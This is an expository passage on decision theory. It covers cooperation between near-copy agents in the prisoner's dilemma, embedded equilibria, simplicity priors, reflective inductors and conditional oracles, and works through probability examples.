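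Whether near-copies cooperate depends on when each is ready to start. Suppose player 1 has α = 0.15 and player 2 has α = 0.14, with the same pool of policies. Both start cooperating after four rounds and keep cooperating. If player 2 instead has α = 0.1, it would wait for seven rounds, so player 1 cooperates alone in the fifth. Both then conclude that they are not copies and defect forever. Two CliqueBots with different texts also defect against each other, but the agents here can cooperate despite some differences.

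### Embedded equilibria

Two agents that end up cooperating are not in a Nash equilibrium, because either would gain by defecting if the other's move stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two new kinds of equilibrium for agents that treat their own moves as evidence.

A subjective embedded equilibrium consists of a policy and a set of beliefs for each player, which must meet two conditions:

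1. Each player's policy gives it the highest expected payoff according to its own beliefs, when it predicts the other's behaviour separately for each move it could make.
2. Each player's beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens.

The second condition doesn't cover moves that nobody makes. If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that player 2 defects given that player 1 does is zero divided by zero. Meulemans and colleagues define this probability as a limit. Suppose player 1 believes that both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. For every positive ε, the probability that player 2 defects given that player 1 does is 1, so it is also 1 in the limit as ε goes to 0. Player 1 then expects a payoff of 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. If player 2 has the same beliefs, both cooperate and see nothing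 that contradicts their beliefs, so mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

The result depends on which limit we take. Suppose player 1 instead gives the probability ε to the outcome where it defects alone. In the limit, both players are again certain to cooperate. But player 1 now believes that player 2 would have cooperated even if player 1 had defected, so defecting is worth 2. No observation can show which of the two beliefs is correct, because they differ only about a move that player 1 never makes.

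With known payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this kind if each player believes that, if it defected, the other would cooperate with probability at most 1/2. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium if each believes that, if it cooperated, the other would cooperate with probability at most 1/2. Neither player sees the other's move before choosing its own. An outcome in which only one player cooperates is never such an equilibrium, because the cooperator gets −1 and knows that defecting would give it at least 0.

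In an embedded equilibrium, the players know one another's policies and, instead of holding private beliefs, share a probability distribution over the universes that were possible. This distribution might reflect genetic kinship, or a designer's decision to make a program play against itself. The players use it to judge what would follow from moves they never make. For exact copies, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium in the limit where only matching moves are possible. If the distribution makes the players' policies independent, the other player's behaviour stays fixed when one player considers a change, so every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some distribution. Correlated equilibria, like Nash equilibria, always hold the other players' behaviour fixed.

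Meulemans and colleagues also prove that their agents' play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium when the agents play a game repeatedly, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each agent must give some positive probability to the universe it is actually in, a condition called a grain of truth. If the agents all start with the same beliefs, their play also comes close to an embedded equilibrium. The theorem doesn't determine which one. Copies with α = 0.15 approach mutual cooperation, while copies with α = 0.05 stay at mutual defection.

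### Is a copy the simpler hypothesis?

Much depends on α, and Meulemans and colleagues appeal to simplicity to justify a large value. In a Solomonoff prior, a standard way to formalise Occam's razor, each extra bit in the shortest description of a hypothesis halves its probability. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated agents of this size takes about 2,000 bits, while a universe with two copies takes about 1,000, plus a short instruction to run the program twice.

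They also prove that every Solomonoff prior links an agent's behaviour to its environment, which may contain other agents. For some pairs of agent and environment, the link is as strong as we like. This holds whichever programming language we use to measure description length.

The argument is a good reason to set α above 0, but a weaker reason to make it large. The saving of 1,000 bits comes from comparing two copies of one policy with one particular pair of different policies. There are far more pairs of different policies than pairs of copies, and α depends on the totals over all pairs of each kind. The formula for the probability of a copy already includes the saving, because the history has probability m_k for copies and m_k² for independent players. So α only has to reflect roughly how many bits it takes to say "run the same program again" compared with "now run another program", and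 this does depend on the language.

A simplicity prior also works against cooperation, because "always defect" is one of the shortest possible policies and so gets a lot of weight, which keeps m_k high. The argument for cooperation is much stronger when the players have matched each other in some unusual way. If only one policy in a million fits their shared history, an α just above one in a million is enough for cooperation.

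### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

In the example with the two copies, the grain of truth is easy to arrange because both players either defect forever or defect for some number of rounds and then cooperate forever, and all these policies are in the pool. This is much harder to arrange for an agent that considers a very wide range of universes. If the agent's own policy is missing from the pool, we can add it, but this changes the agent's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which may then be missing from the new pool. Considering every computable universe doesn't help, because an agent that plans optimally over all of them is not itself computable.

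Leike and colleagues showed that reflective oracles solve the problem for ordinary agents, and Meulemans and colleagues extend the solution to agents that predict themselves. They also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. A reflective oracle answers questions about any program the user chooses, whereas the inductor answers questions about a single predictor, such as "after this history, does the predictor give the next bit a probability above p of being 1?" The predictor is a weighted mixture of all programs of a certain kind, and these programs may query the inductor, so the predictor has to predict programs that use its own predictions. Like a reflective oracle, the inductor may randomise when the probability equals p, and there is a proof that it exists.

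The two devices differ in how they treat programs that never finish. A reflective oracle may answer as though such a program had produced an output, which can affect predictions in arbitrary ways. The inductor leaves the missing probability out of the mixture. But all agents that use the inductor must share one prior, and each program must limit its number of queries for the next bit before making any of them. This limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future, although agents can approximate it by looking further ahead as time goes on.

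Agents that use the inductor still need a shared fixed point. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether a given prior allows only one inductor, and they list as a limitation that all agents must use the same one. They would like agents to reach consistent predictions of each other without an answer worked out in advance. They also expect that any practical approximation, such as a neural network, will probably lack the grain of truth that their theorems require.

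### Beliefs that experience never corrects

The equilibrium conditions barely constrain agents that have to learn their payoffs from experience. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, Player 1 could cooperate forever with a constant defector if it believed that defecting would reduce its payoff by 1,000, since it would never defect and so never learn that this belief was false.

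Ordinary agents can fall into the same trap, but agents that treat their moves as evidence may be more prone to it, because they can believe that departing from their usual behaviour would be a sign that they live in a bad universe. Deliberate experiments might correct such beliefs, but an agent that tries actions at random may do itself irreversible harm.

In this setting, an ordinary agent can even learn to cooperate with its copy because of a false belief. Suppose it gives probability α to the hypothesis that its surroundings copy whatever it does. A record of matching moves supports this hypothesis as strongly as it supports the hypothesis of an identical opponent, so the threshold for α is the same. The agent then cooperates because it thinks its move causes the other player's, and it will observe nothing that reveals the mistake as long as the moves keep matching.

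A causal decision theorist who knows how the game works defects, as Lewis would, even if she is sure that the other player is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning treats a decision as an intervention from outside, whereas an agent's deliberation is part of the universe it is trying to predict. They also have a practical motive, since current AI models learn what tends to accompany an action and can't easily isolate its effects. Neither point refutes the causal theorist. She can care only about what her act brings about without thinking that she stands outside the universe, and a quantity isn't the right one to maximise just because a model can easily compute it.

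The theory partly helps supporters of functional decision theory, who have to explain what it means for a deterministic procedure to give an output that it doesn't actually give. An agent that is unsure which program it is running can treat each move as a real possibility and consider what else would be true if it made that move. In the example with the two copies, some of this uncertainty remains in every round. But an agent that became certain of its own move would again need a limit to assign a value to the other move.

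### Conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor proposed conditional oracles to supply such values. They compare what would follow from different moves. A question to a conditional oracle names four programs, A₁, B₁, A₂ and B₂. It asks whether A₁ is more likely to output 1, given that B₁ does, than A₂ is, given that B₂ does. The oracle must answer yes if

P(A₁ and B₁) × P(B₂) > P(A₂ and B₂) × P(B₁)

and no if the inequality is reversed. To choose a move, a player uses its payoff program for both A₁ and A₂. B₁ outputs 1 if the player cooperates, and B₂ outputs 1 if it defects. The player cooperates if the oracle answers yes.

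If the player never cooperates, both sides of the inequality are 0, so any answer would be allowed. The full definition therefore uses limits, as embedded equilibria do. It requires answers that fit nearby cases in which every move has a small positive probability.

The probabilities come from choosing a whole oracle at random. All the players consult the same one, so their moves can be correlated. A distribution that gives every combination of moves a positive probability is an equilibrium exactly when each player's expected payoff is the same conditional on each of its moves. If one move had a higher conditional payoff, the oracle would have to recommend it every time, and the other move would have probability 0. If the payoffs are equal, the oracle may give either answer, so it can produce the distribution.

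In our game, player 1 is indifferent when

2P(player 2 cooperates | player 1 cooperates) − 1 = 2P(player 2 cooperates | player 1 defects)

The two probabilities must therefore differ by 1/2, the same number that determines whether to cooperate with a possible copy. In one solution, both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each defects alone with probability 1/8. Each player's payoff is then 0.5. There is a similar solution for every shared probability of cooperating between 0 and 1, and each player's payoff equals that probability. Mutual cooperation (probability 1) and mutual defection (probability 0) are also possible.

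Two players with a conditional oracle are therefore much like two matching programs with a reflective oracle, since every level of cooperation is consistent. They can even reach unequal outcomes. Suppose both cooperate 36% of the time, both defect 36% of the time, player 1 defects alone 24% of the time and player 2 defects alone 4% of the time. Each player is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but player 1 gets 0.8 on average and player 2 gets 0.2.

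Copies do better if their source text is identical and neither has a role number or any other input of its own. They then send the oracle exactly the same question, and because they consult the same randomly chosen oracle, they get the same answer. Both therefore always take the same action, so the oracle must answer yes, and both cooperate. An extra space in one program makes the questions different, and the other equilibria become possible again.

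Conditional oracles are less useful in the game of Chicken described earlier, where swerving always yields 2. If all four combinations of moves are possible, indifference means that going straight must also yield 2 on average, so neither driver can expect more than 2. If each driver went straight with probability 1/6, independently of the other, both would get about 2.08 on average. But going straight would then yield 3 × 5/6 = 2.5 on average, more than swerving, so the oracle would have to return "go straight" to both drivers.
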